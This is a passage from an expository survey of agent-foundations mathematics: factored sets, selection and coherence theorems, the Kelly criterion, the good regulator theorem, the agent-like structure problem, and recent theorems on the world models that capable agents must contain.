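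Garrabrant expected the theorem to fail with infinitely many factors, and gave a counterexample. In an infinite row of coins, the events "every coin lands heads" and "every coin lands tails" both depend on every coin, so they should not be orthogonal. If the coins are independent, the first event can have a positive probability only if the later coins are almost certain to land heads, and the second only if they are almost certain to land tails. At least one of the events therefore has probability zero, which makes it independent of every event. The two events are thus independent in every distribution that makes the coins independent, even though they are not orthogonal.

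A history also may not exist when there are infinitely many factors. With infinitely many coin flips, for example, someone can tell whether the number of heads is finite without looking at the first coin, or the first million, but they do have to look at some coins. So there is no smallest set of coins that determines the answer.

Mayer solves this by disregarding events with probability zero. By a classical theorem of Kolmogorov, the number of heads in an infinite row of independent coins is either finite with probability 1 or infinite with probability 1. Whether the number is finite is therefore effectively a constant, and no coins are needed to determine it. A history in Mayer's theory can also vary from case to case, as Garrabrant's conditional histories already did. Two variables are structurally independent exactly when their histories have no source in common, except in cases with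 probability zero. This result generalizes the theory and settles an exact question that Garrabrant had left open, but it doesn't help with finite samples. Mayer has said that one would also want a counterpart to the law of large numbers, to guarantee that enough data bring the researcher close to the truth even if the underlying model is infinite.

### Could a graph do the same?

Some readers of Garrabrant's work doubted that it does more than causal graphs with deterministic nodes. The three-bit chain is a fair test, and a graph can represent the right order there if Z is added to it. Arrows then run from X and Z into Y, and from Y to Q. X and Z are independent but become dependent when Y is known, which identifies Y as their common effect, and the direction of the arrow to Q then follows.

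Finding that graph automatically is harder. A common method deletes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others. X and Z together determine Y, so once both are known, Y is trivially independent of Q. The method therefore deletes the link between Y and Q, even though Q is a copy of Y. A researcher who knows that Y is a function of X and Z can skip that test. But someone still has to think of adding Z and know when to make such an exception, whereas Garrabrant's definitions need no exceptions of this kind.

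One sceptic asked what had been gained if picking the right factored set was no easier than guessing that Z mattered. A defender answered that the theory makes people consider every possible variable. But the defender admitted that this was an impression from working with both approaches, and knew of no written procedure. The sceptic has the stronger argument so far on inference from data.

Another reader suggested that a factored set is a two-layer graph, with independent random sources at the top and observed variables below, each a function of some of the sources. Garrabrant replied that this picture seems natural only to people who are comparing his theory with Pearl's, and that graphs are no longer useful to someone working within the theory. He added that part of the disagreement came from his interest in uses other than statistical inference. The two-layer picture is accurate, but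 d-separation doesn't find all the independences in it because it ignores what the functions are, so one would still need something like conditional orthogonality.

A third objection concerns the word "before". If Alice looks inside three envelopes and Bob looks inside ten, including Alice's three, then Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's. The same is true if Alice tells Bob what was in her three and he opens seven more, or if Bob opens all ten and tells Alice about three of them, even though in the last case Bob's knowledge causes Alice's. The relation seems to mean only that Alice's knowledge depends on fewer basic facts. Garrabrant largely endorsed a reply conceding that "causal" was not quite the right word. He thought the example pointed to the biggest difference between his theory of time and Pearl's.

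Garrabrant also sees the method as a way to find out which concepts are basic. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and the two properties are independent. Someone could instead call the symbol "grue" if it is green and 0 or blue and 1, and "bleen" otherwise. The two-bit theorem puts both colour and number strictly before the grue-or-bleen distinction, so colour is more basic than grueness in an exact sense. This order depends on the data, not on the choice of words. If colour were structurally independent of grueness instead, the theorem would make number the derived property.

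*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) takes a different approach to deterministic relations. It starts from the observation, which Garrabrant also uses, that Y is a function of X exactly when Y is independent of itself given X, and that standard graphs can't express this. It replaces graphs with *hypergraphs*, in which one arrow can connect whole groups of variables and each arrow stands for an independent mechanism. Hypergraphs can capture functional relations and also causal graphs with loops, which Garrabrant's order doesn't allow. The chess player's apparent loop between move and result could then stay in the diagram, with no need to separate a rough idea of the result from the result itself.

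### Agents inside the world

Garrabrant said in 2021 that many of the applications he was most excited about used factored sets to describe situations, not to infer them from data. One was a definition of observation for an agent that is part of its world. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant says that A *observes* E if two conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
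2. Given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

The agent can then decide as though E were true, because its choice can't affect whether E happens and makes no difference to anything it cares about if E is false. For example, someone deciding what to do if it rains can assume it is raining, because the plan doesn't change the weather or what happens on a dry day.

The definition explains what is odd about two problems discussed under infra-Bayesianism. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees whether the first box is full, but whether it is full depends on what the agent would do, so the first condition fails. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice has no effect on the coin, but if the coin had landed tails, the agent's willingness to pay on heads would have decided whether it received $1 million. The second condition therefore fails, and the agent can't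 safely reason as though only heads mattered.

Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value fixes every factor in its history. Asking what would happen if that variable had been different is then unambiguous. When X and Z are the factors, X is counterfactable but Y is not, because one could change Y by changing either X or Z. Garrabrant also allows a weaker version, which is enough when the ambiguity doesn't affect the variables of interest. In the chain of three bits, for example, Q depends on X and Z only through Y, so it doesn't matter which of them someone changes to get a different Y.

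This makes some progress on Soares and Fallenstein's question of what "would" happen if a deterministic program took another action. It gives an exact test for whether such a question has a clear answer, but only after someone has specified a set of possible outcomes and factored it. For a program playing against its own copy, the difficult part is deciding whether the two moves share a factor, and the modeller has to do that without help from the definition.

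MIRI promised on its introductory page that future writing would explore agents of this kind. Garrabrant published another post on counterfactuals in late 2022, but *Factored space models* still discusses agents only speculatively. There is no theorem about how well an agent using these definitions would do.

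## What is a selection theorem, and which results did the programme start from?

Garrabrant's definitions concern an agent's choices, not the mechanism that makes them. In 2019 he also asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth turned such questions into a research programme. He proposed proving theorems about what evolution, machine-learning training and competitive markets tend to produce.

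### Type signatures and selection

In programming, a function's *type signature* specifies what kind of data it takes in and returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature because both turn one number into another. Wentworth wanted to find the type signature of an agent, which includes what parts an agent has, what kind of data could represent each part, how the parts exchange information, and how they correspond to the brain or network that contains them.

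*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) illustrates the idea with a designer who tests two cleaning robots. One represents the world as whatever its camera shows, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it behaves as if it were in that room. The other remembers its surroundings and moves to get a better view. The designer keeps only the second. An agent playing Pac-Man would do well with the simpler representation, though, since the screen shows everything it needs.

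A *selection theorem* is a result about which type signatures selection will favour in some broad class of environments. It may describe only the best possible agents, without showing that a real selection process would find them. Wentworth could therefore count several much older results as selection theorems.

Rohin Shah, summarizing the proposal for a newsletter, first described its purpose as predicting what kinds of agents people will build. Wentworth replied that he cared most about humans. Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one, that each person maximizes a utility function, is wrong. Evolution selected humans, so a selection theorem might supply a better assumption. Researchers might also use such a theorem to work out what to look for inside a trained network that had developed goals of its own.

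Wentworth also applies the idea to much simpler systems, such as the bacterium *E. coli*. He discussed its search for sugar in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). In the comments on *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he said he wanted to know the sense in which a bacterium approximately maximizes expected utility and a rock does not.

### Coherence theorems

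If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap to a drink they prefer, a trader can return them to their original drink three cents poorer. Inconsistent beliefs can also cost money. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, can end up buying both for $1.20 when only one will pay out.

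Both people follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. *Coherence theorems* connect avoiding dominated strategies, or obeying axioms of consistent preference, with maximizing expected utility. In Wentworth's summary, any strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to maximizing expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities. This equivalence is only in behaviour, so the agent acts as if it calculated expected utilities but need not actually calculate them.

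The theorems need strong assumptions. *Understanding Selection Theorems* says the agent must have a resource, such as money, that it can always exchange and an observer can measure, and its actions must be bets on the state of the world. Leonard Savage's version requires a preference order over all possible actions and rationality assumptions that, according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), most current systems do not satisfy.

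*There are no coherence theorems* raises a more basic objection. It denies that any theorem shows that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, though writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from several axioms. One, *completeness*, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obeying the axioms match an expected-utility calculation, but not that anything bad happens to an agent that violates them. A commenter on the essay called its title plainly wrong, and thought the critics needed a better argument against completeness and against other ways of showing that incoherent agents lose money.

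### Agents that act like committees

A small example supports the critics on completeness. Suppose a committee with two members holds one of three job offers, and the members score the offers differently:

| Offer | First member | Second member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rome | 3 | 2 |
| Rome, lower pay | 2 | 1 |
| Oslo | 1 | 3 |

The committee accepts a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses. It will exchange the lower-paid Rome job for the better-paid one, but it refuses every swap between Oslo and either Rome job. A single utility function would therefore have to rate Oslo equal to both Rome jobs, which would make the Rome jobs equal to each other. But the committee prefers the better-paid one, so no single utility function describes it. No trader can, however, return it to a job it has already traded away, or leave it with one both members like less, because every swap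 it accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers neither.

Wentworth calls such members *subagents*. He arrived at them after failing to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. Whether a market as a whole accepts a trade depends on who holds what at the time, and nobody can bet on that internal state. Economists already knew that a market may not behave like any single "representative agent". Wentworth thinks the description also fits people, because their moral insights often seem to him like bargains between parts that value different things. This is an impression, not a theorem. He argued the point about markets in a public debate with Yudkowsky. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character representing him complains that alignment researchers lack "the most basic theory of agents".

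Wentworth proved the subagents result only for choices without uncertainty, and conjectured a version with probabilities. Bargaining poses a difficulty for that version. Suppose the committee will be offered a swap that takes 1 point from the first member and gives the second 5, and later another that does the reverse. If it votes on each swap separately, it refuses both. A binding agreement to accept both would gain each member 4 points. A committee that makes every such bargain, has shared beliefs and can randomize will maximize some fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is a single utility function. So a committee will last only if something obstructs bargaining or its members disagree about the facts.

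### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion is the only one of the starting results that is directly about selection. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can repeatedly bet any share of their wealth on heads at even odds. Starting with $1, a gambler who always stakes the same share has these results after 100 bets:

| Share staked | Median wealth | Average wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
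| 10% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 50% | $0.03 | $13,781 |
| 100% | $0 | about $83 million |

If f is the share staked, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows on average by

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per bet, which is highest at f = 0.2. The theorem is that in a long series of independent bets, an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth achieves, with probability 1, the highest long-run growth rate. If bets like these decide who stays in business, the survivors will tend to bet this way, whether or not anyone has a reason to value the logarithm of wealth.

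This also shows that a coherent agent may not survive. The gambler who stakes everything is a consistent expected-utility maximizer whose utility is wealth, but is almost certain to be ruined. Unlike coherence theorems, the Kelly criterion gives a reason to expect this gambler to disappear.

Kelly betting's long-run advantage may take a while to appear, though. If a million gamblers each stake everything on separate coins, about 6,000 are left after ten bets, and together they hold about four times as much as a million Kelly bettors would. The last of them is likely to go broke after about 27 bets. If they had all bet on the same coin, a single tails would have ruined everyone.

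*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a related model to copies of an AI system. Each copy chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and humans reward one or the other. The model assumes that a common state governs selection, so the same action is rewarded for every copy at once. In the simplest model of this kind, only copies that chose the rewarded action continue. If humans reward the task 70% of the time, a population in which every copy always does the task dies out the first time humans reward observing the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 70% of the copies do the task. This result is exact within the model, but whether developers or customers select AI systems this way is an empirical question.

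### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these always responds to the same state in the same way.

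That is much less than the title suggests. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room is below 20 degrees meets the condition. So does a device that does the same thing in every state, if that works best. The regulator also observes the whole state, so it doesn't have to infer anything hidden.

In Wentworth's repair, the *Gooder Regulator Theorem* (2021), the regulator receives only partial evidence and must store a summary of it before learning what task it will face. Wentworth considered regulators that perform as well as possible while storing as little information as possible. He proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the summary corresponds one to one with the Bayesian probabilities of the hidden states, given the evidence.

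For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one, and the regulator sees four flips. They can come out in 16 ways, but only the number of heads matters:

| Heads in four flips | Probability that the coin favours heads |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 6% |

If the only possible task is an even-money bet on which way the coin is biased, the regulator needs to remember only one bit, recording which answer is likelier. If the bet may come at any odds, the regulator must distinguish all five probabilities. It gains nothing by also remembering the order of the flips.

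This is a real argument for a world model, because the regulator needs the probabilities for tasks it has not yet seen. But the theorem assumes a separate memory and a pressure to keep it small, a bottleneck Wentworth described as "somewhat-artificial". The proof does not show that training or evolution would build such a memory. Alfred Harwood, who published a generalization of the original theorem in 2025, calls that result a toy model that is probably useless for most practical control problems, but values it for what it might reveal about agents.

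### Does selection remove dominated strategies?

A person with circular preferences among drinks loses money only if someone offers the right swaps in the right order. If nobody does, the fault does no harm and there is no selection pressure against it. Even if the fault is harmful, evolution may not find the better design when every small step towards it is also harmful. Wentworth therefore expects selection to favour the dominating strategy only "all else equal", and only if the process can find it.

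In an October 2021 analysis of the programme, Adam Shimi separated selection *mechanisms*, such as natural selection, from selection *criteria*, such as never accepting a certain loss. To apply a theorem about a criterion, someone must show that a real process enforces the criterion and that the environment contains situations where each fault would be selected against. Assuming more varied environments makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because fewer real environments are that varied.

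Shimi also pointed out that the existing theorems constrain only behaviour, while Wentworth wanted to know about internal structure. A selection process could always produce an odd design that works, so Shimi expected theorems about structure to cover most of the agents that selection favours rather than all of them. But researchers could test such a theorem by training many systems and examining their internals.

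Shah agreed that coherence arguments need a further premise, such as a resource that the agent values only as a means to other things. He still thought the research more useful than other alignment work he had seen proposed, but was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI. Wentworth accepted much of the criticism of coherence theorems, and said that their hidden assumptions were the main reason they failed for humans. Shah had also suggested that training would select agents that don't waste resources, and that such agents would act like expected-utility maximizers. Wentworth replied that agents trained by reinforcement learning often have internal state, as humans do, which the theorems don't allow for, and Shah added the missing condition.

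In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth considers which designs a selection process can find. He expects the important theorems to concern optima that are *broad*, meaning that small changes to the design do little harm, and *robust*, meaning that small changes to the environment do little harm. He suspects that such optima are modular, with parts that interact only through narrow connections, so that a change inside one part could leave the rest working. In simulations, modular systems evolve when goals vary in a modular way.

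However, a calculation Wentworth offered in support of this implies the opposite. Suppose that near the optimum, a design with parameters x and y loses (x² + y² + 2cxy)/2 in performance, where c measures how strongly the parameters interact. The determinant of the second derivatives, a standard measure of a peak's width, is 1 − c², and a smaller determinant means a broader peak. The area in which the loss stays below a given limit is proportional to 1/√(1 − c²), so it is about 2.3 times as large at c = 0.9 as at c = 0. Wentworth observed that interaction makes the determinant smaller, but concluded that the broadest peaks have little interaction. His other arguments for modularity do not depend on this calculation, but they are informal.

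### Is "agent" the right category?

DragonGod, a reviewer who was enthusiastic about the programme, doubted that it should be about agents. Language models that have only learned to predict text are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might not cover them. DragonGod proposed studying every product of an optimization process instead. This would avoid assuming that optimization produces agents, but we may learn little about any particular system from a theorem that covers everything from brains to sorting algorithms.

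*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference used to describe it. If so, a theorem about agents would have to specify a frame, and the paper does not settle which ways of choosing one are defensible. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to later work.

The programme can accommodate part of this objection. Wentworth's list of open questions includes whether selected systems have well-defined goals or world models at all, so a theorem could show that they don't. But each of the starting results assumes something that already bets, chooses or regulates, so none of them addresses that question.

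### The agent-like structure problem

These results use different assumptions and even different definitions of success, so the programme is a family of problems. Wentworth expected most theorems to cover one aspect of agents at a time, and hoped that a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency" would eventually unite them. Some of these problems are well-posed. The Kelly criterion and the Gooder Regulator Theorem, for example, are exact and proved.

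The programme's most ambitious goal is to answer Garrabrant's question from 2019. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof, or for a disproof with a proof of some weaker version. Under the criteria in Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), the theorem must show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. A search process here is a part that receives a problem, returns a plan, and exchanges no other information with the rest of the system. Showing that a system merely *behaves* as if it had these parts does not count, which excludes coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem.

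The commenter Alex Flint offered two counterexamples to the claim. A virus can make an entire population cough without planning anything, and a short program can take over thousands of computers. Another commenter replied that very few possible states of a computer contain such a program, so one is unlikely to be there unless a planner put it there. Flint answered that very few arrangements of atoms contain a human planner either.

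Flint also described an algorithm that would plan without storing a distinct world model. It keeps a single plan, repeatedly samples possible worlds, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in them. It should eventually reach the same plan as a conventional planner, though Flint thought it would need more computation. Flint suggested trying to prove that the most efficient planners must keep their world model separate from their planning.

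Wentworth said that a counterexample might only reveal something missing from his description of the problem. He also said that a proof could use any realistic mathematical framework, while a disproof would have to rule out all of them. This is sensible, because a badly chosen framework could make a true idea look false. But it means an outsider who found a working system with no search process could not tell whether they had refuted the claim. The problem was therefore not yet well-posed by the standard MIRI's critics applied.

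Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to formalize the problem with a team of six. They imagine running every policy in one class in every environment in a second class, and keeping only the policies that perform well. The environments must be varied, because a policy of following the left-hand wall always succeeds in mazes without loops, and nobody would call it an agent.

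A lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, could also pass the test. With two possible observations per turn, the twentieth turn alone needs 2²⁰ entries, or more than a million. Altair therefore limits the length of the policy's description. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood points out that even perfectly compressed entries take more space as their number grows, so a short enough program must do some of the computing itself. The limit excludes tables but still allows many other programs that are not agents.

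Altair wanted a formula that takes a policy's length, running time and how far its performance falls short of ideal, and gives the least "agent structure" the policy could have. Ideally, this minimum would approach 1, the score of a perfect agent, as the policies ran longer and performed better. But nobody had defined agent structure, and Altair wrote that there was not yet even a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be a mathematical statement that is either true or false.

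Few researchers have worked on the problem. Kwa later remarked that there had been little work on selection theorems, perhaps because they were too hard for the field as it stood. A reader of Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* worried about how anyone would know whether such research was making progress, much as Open Philanthropy's reviewers had worried about MIRI's. Altair has one good answer, that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Altair's research group Dovetail, explains that a disproof would mean systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents. The group expects such systems to be less dangerous.

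The same page still describes the problem as a "pre-formal conjecture", and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a full formal version. The most direct step towards one is *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, which Winter Cross wrote during a Dovetail fellowship. Cross models policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and proves that all automata meeting certain robustness standards share a structural feature. The proof goes from behaviour to structure, as Wentworth wanted, but it does not show that the automata contain a world model or a search process. Theorists have made more progress by setting search aside and studying only world models.

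## What has been proved about the world models that capable agents must have?

A *world model* is information in an agent from which one can predict the effects of its actions on the environment. Since 2024, theorists have proved that an agent must have a world model if it does well on a wide enough range of tasks. In most of the proofs, an observer gives the agent a series of decisions whose best answer depends on an unknown probability, finds the point where the agent switches from one answer to the other, and calculates the probability from that point.

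### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in a world described by a causal graph. Someone then changes the world and tells the agent how, and the agent has to find a good policy for the new situation.

Suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether a plant will flower, and the plant flowers 80% of the time in a heated greenhouse. An experimenter heats the greenhouse with probability q and otherwise cuts off the buds. The agent knows q but doesn't see what the experimenter did. The chance of flowers is 0.8q, which is more than half when q is above 0.625, so the agent should guess "flowers" above that point. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate the 80% as 0.5/0.625. If the agent switches at a different point when the experimenter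 chills the greenhouse instead of heating it, then temperature affects flowering.

Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all tasks of this kind, the best policies under every mixture of such changes determine the causal graph, with its probabilities, for all the variables that influence the agent's score. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that alters the spread of the scores but never their average. If the agent has a little regret, the observer can still recover an approximate model, but its errors grow in proportion to the regret and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

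An agent that adapts to every change must have learned which variables cause which, something that statistics alone often can't determine. But the theorem applies only to agents that can adapt to every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, including variables they can't observe. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, so it covers predictions and classifications but not a robot moving around a room.

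### Betting on how often an action works

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A world model here is a table of these probabilities.

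The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is a sequence of outcomes, each to be achieved immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of outcomes in its longest sequence.

Suppose a robot's gripper is over a cup, and closing the gripper picks up the cup with an unknown probability p. An observer can find p as follows:

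1. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot must start by pressing a left or a right button, and then try to pick up the cup n times. If it pressed left, it achieves the goal if at most k attempts succeed. If it pressed right, it achieves the goal if more than k succeed.
2. Once the robot has pressed a button, it can't improve its chances, because every attempt is the same action in the same state. Only the first choice matters.
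3. The robot should press left if "at most k" has a probability of at least 1/2, and right otherwise.
4. The observer repeats this for every k from 0 to n. The robot switches from right to left at the median number of successes, which is within 1 of np. Dividing by n gives an estimate of p.

With ten attempts and p = 0.3, the robot's best choices are these:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Best button |
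| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | Left |

The switch at 3 implies that p is about 3/10.

The agent need not be perfect. Suppose that on every goal up to the required depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the error in the estimate of p is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of attempts. (The paper states this in terms of depth, which is one more than twice the number of attempts.) With 400 attempts and p = 1/2, the limit is 0.025 for a perfect agent. For one that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the limit is still 0.079. The theorem can tolerate so much failure because it assumes that the agent never randomizes. An agent that always presses the wrong button for some k succeeds only if the less likely outcome occurs, so even a lax standard rules this out when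 that outcome is unlikely enough.

Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, the limit on the error for a perfect agent with 400 attempts is about 0.0016. This is more than p, so the agent's world model may give the event a probability of zero.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. An agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve right after its first action, even if its choices don't narrow down the value of any transition probability. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

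The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Still, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which suggested that good average performance might be enough for the method to work.

### Agents that randomize or sometimes fail

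An agent that pressed each button half the time, whatever k was, would have at least half the best possible chance on every goal, but its choices would reveal nothing about p. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore requires δ to be below 1/2 and looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the left button. With 400 attempts, δ = 0.02 and p = 1/2, the error is at most about 0.034.

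Cifuentes also found simpler bets. "At most k successes in 400 attempts" covers an enormous number of possible sequences, but for agents that don't randomize, a choice between two sequences is enough, one a run of successes and the other a run of failures. When p is 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have probability 0.240, so a perfect agent will prefer three failures to a single success, but a single success to four failures. These two choices alone imply that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow the range, with an error that shrinks roughly like (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

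Real agents are competent at only some things. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, require a model only of *affordances*, the actions that will do roughly what the agent intends in a given state. A robot whose gripper is next to a block needs to know what happens when it tries to pick the block up, but not what happens when it makes the same movement from across the room.

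Their theorem also covers agents that exceed a regret limit on some tasks. For tasks of depth 400, if the agent exceeds a limit of 0.02 with probability at most 10%, an estimated probability has at most a 4.2% chance of being off by more than about 0.046. This calculation requires failures on different tasks to be independent, which is hard to accept because the bets for neighbouring values of k all depend on the same p. An agent that misjudges p will probably get many of them wrong together.

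### Low regret on average

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only that the agent's regret be low on average over all states, actions, next states and values of k. The agent may randomize, and it may fail completely on some bets. Regret is the proportion by which the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success, so an agent that achieves 54% when 60% is possible has a regret of 0.1.

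A wrong bet costs little when the two sides are nearly equal. The *margin* m of a bet is the distance between 1/2 and the probability of "at most k". If the agent chooses the worse side with probability w, its regret is

w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

For example, if the better side wins 75% of the time, the margin is 1/4. An agent that always chose the other side would win 25% of the time, so its regret would be 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3, which matches the formula.

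Nayebi's proof divides the bets at some margin γ. For bets with a smaller margin, it assumes the worst, that the agent is always wrong. There are not many of these, because the number of successes is rarely far from np. For the other bets, low average regret limits how often the agent can be wrong. The average error over all transition probabilities is then at most

t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n

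where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For example, with a margin of 1/4, 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, t is about 1.73 and c is 2/3. The first two terms are then 0.087 and 0.03, which total 0.117. Adding up the constants in the proof gives about 0.009 for the last term.

The usefulness of this result depends on the size of the environment. The limit of 0.117 is informative when there are two possible next states, but it guarantees nothing useful when there are 100. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 100 next states must add up to 1, so they average 0.01. Guessing zero for all of them would therefore give an average error of only 0.01, which is already well below the limit.

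More attempts would not help, because c is never above 1 and so the regret term is at least 0.02 however large n is. A sharper version of the theorem accounts for how small most of the probabilities are, but it has the same regret term.

An example shows that this is not just a loose proof. An agent that always presses left and then acts at random until it has made its n attempts knows nothing about its environment. It will eventually make them all, because the goals have no deadline. With 100 possible next states, most transitions are so rare that "at most k" is nearly always the better bet, so the agent's average regret is below 0.01 and it easily meets the theorem's condition. In a large environment, the condition therefore forces an agent to know something only if the average regret is less than 1 divided by the number of states.

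*World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses sets of goals that each isolate one transition, so competence at those goals gives a guarantee about that transition alone rather than an average across transitions. This suits agents with uneven abilities, and many easy bets on rare events can't hide ignorance about an important one.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent sees only part of its environment. According to Cifuentes, an observer can still recover the hidden transition probabilities, but Nayebi argues that this is impossible in general. Their answers seem to conflict, but they make different assumptions about the agent's goals.

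Cifuentes's goals refer to the true states, including those the agent can't see. A blindfolded robot can press a button and then act at random until it has made enough attempts on the cup. It may never find out whether it achieved the goal, but choosing the right button still depends on p. Cifuentes points out that this argument might no longer work if the robot lost something by taking longer. The argument also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the states.

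Nayebi's goals are of this observable kind. The agent bets on whether a fixed series of actions will lead to one of certain observations. Low average regret means that the agent is rarely wrong when the margin is wide. But the bets reveal only which outcome is likelier, so an agent would bet the same way whether the probability was 60% or 90%. To find the actual probability, the observer also offers lotteries with known chances of winning, and sees which of them the agent prefers to a bet on the observation. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most

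2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.02 give 0.0425, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. Reducing that error to about 0.07 would require an average regret of 0.001.

Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closest of these results to a claim about an agent's internal structure. Suppose a robot watches someone put a key into one of two drawers and close both. The drawers now look the same wherever the key is, and the robot must bet on whether opening the left drawer will reveal it. If the robot's memory is in the same state whichever drawer holds the key, it will bet "yes" with the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong half the time on average over the two. A robot that remembered where the key went would never be wrong.

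The general theorem concerns two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has an average regret of at least c/2 on those bets. This bound is 1/3 when γ = 1/4, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can confuse such histories in at most 6% of cases.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines what an agent must store in memory. In the earlier theorems, someone tells the agent which task it faces or what has changed, and the observer extracts the model by varying that information. In this paper, the agent has only its own experience, so anything it knows about its situation must be in its memory.

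Nayebi draws bolder conclusions about the organization of memory, and some of the terms imply more than the proofs establish. For example, Nayebi proves "informational modularity" for agents whose tasks fall into separate groups. The proof shows that memory must keep the distinctions that matter to each group, but not that it must keep them in separate parts. A single number that encoded everything would also satisfy the theorem. Similarly, an agent that faces changing conditions must remember which condition it is in whenever that affects its bets. Nayebi compares the variables that track this to emotions, but makes clear that the comparison is about function, not feelings.

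Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same bets have memories that correspond one to one, provided they remember nothing beyond the distinctions their bets require. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, raises the similar question of whether two models that make identical predictions must use concepts that can be translated into each other. Nayebi's result implies that the answer is yes for these agents, but translating one memory into the other might need an enormous dictionary with no pattern to it.

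### Why counterfactuals are out of reach

Even a perfect table of transition probabilities doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose patients have a 50% chance of recovering whether or not they take a drug. The drug might do nothing, so that the same patients would recover either way. Or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but a patient who recovered without the drug would also have recovered with it in the first case and would have stayed ill in the second.

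Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to prove that transition probabilities are not enough to answer such questions in general. An agent could therefore make every bet perfectly without knowing which model was true. Transition probabilities are enough only in an environment without randomness, where the current state and action determine the next state.

Transition probabilities also leave out some ordinary causal knowledge. If a state has two variables that change together, the probabilities usually can't show which one affects the other. An agent of the kind in the 2024 theorem would have to know this. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

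### How much must be inside the agent?

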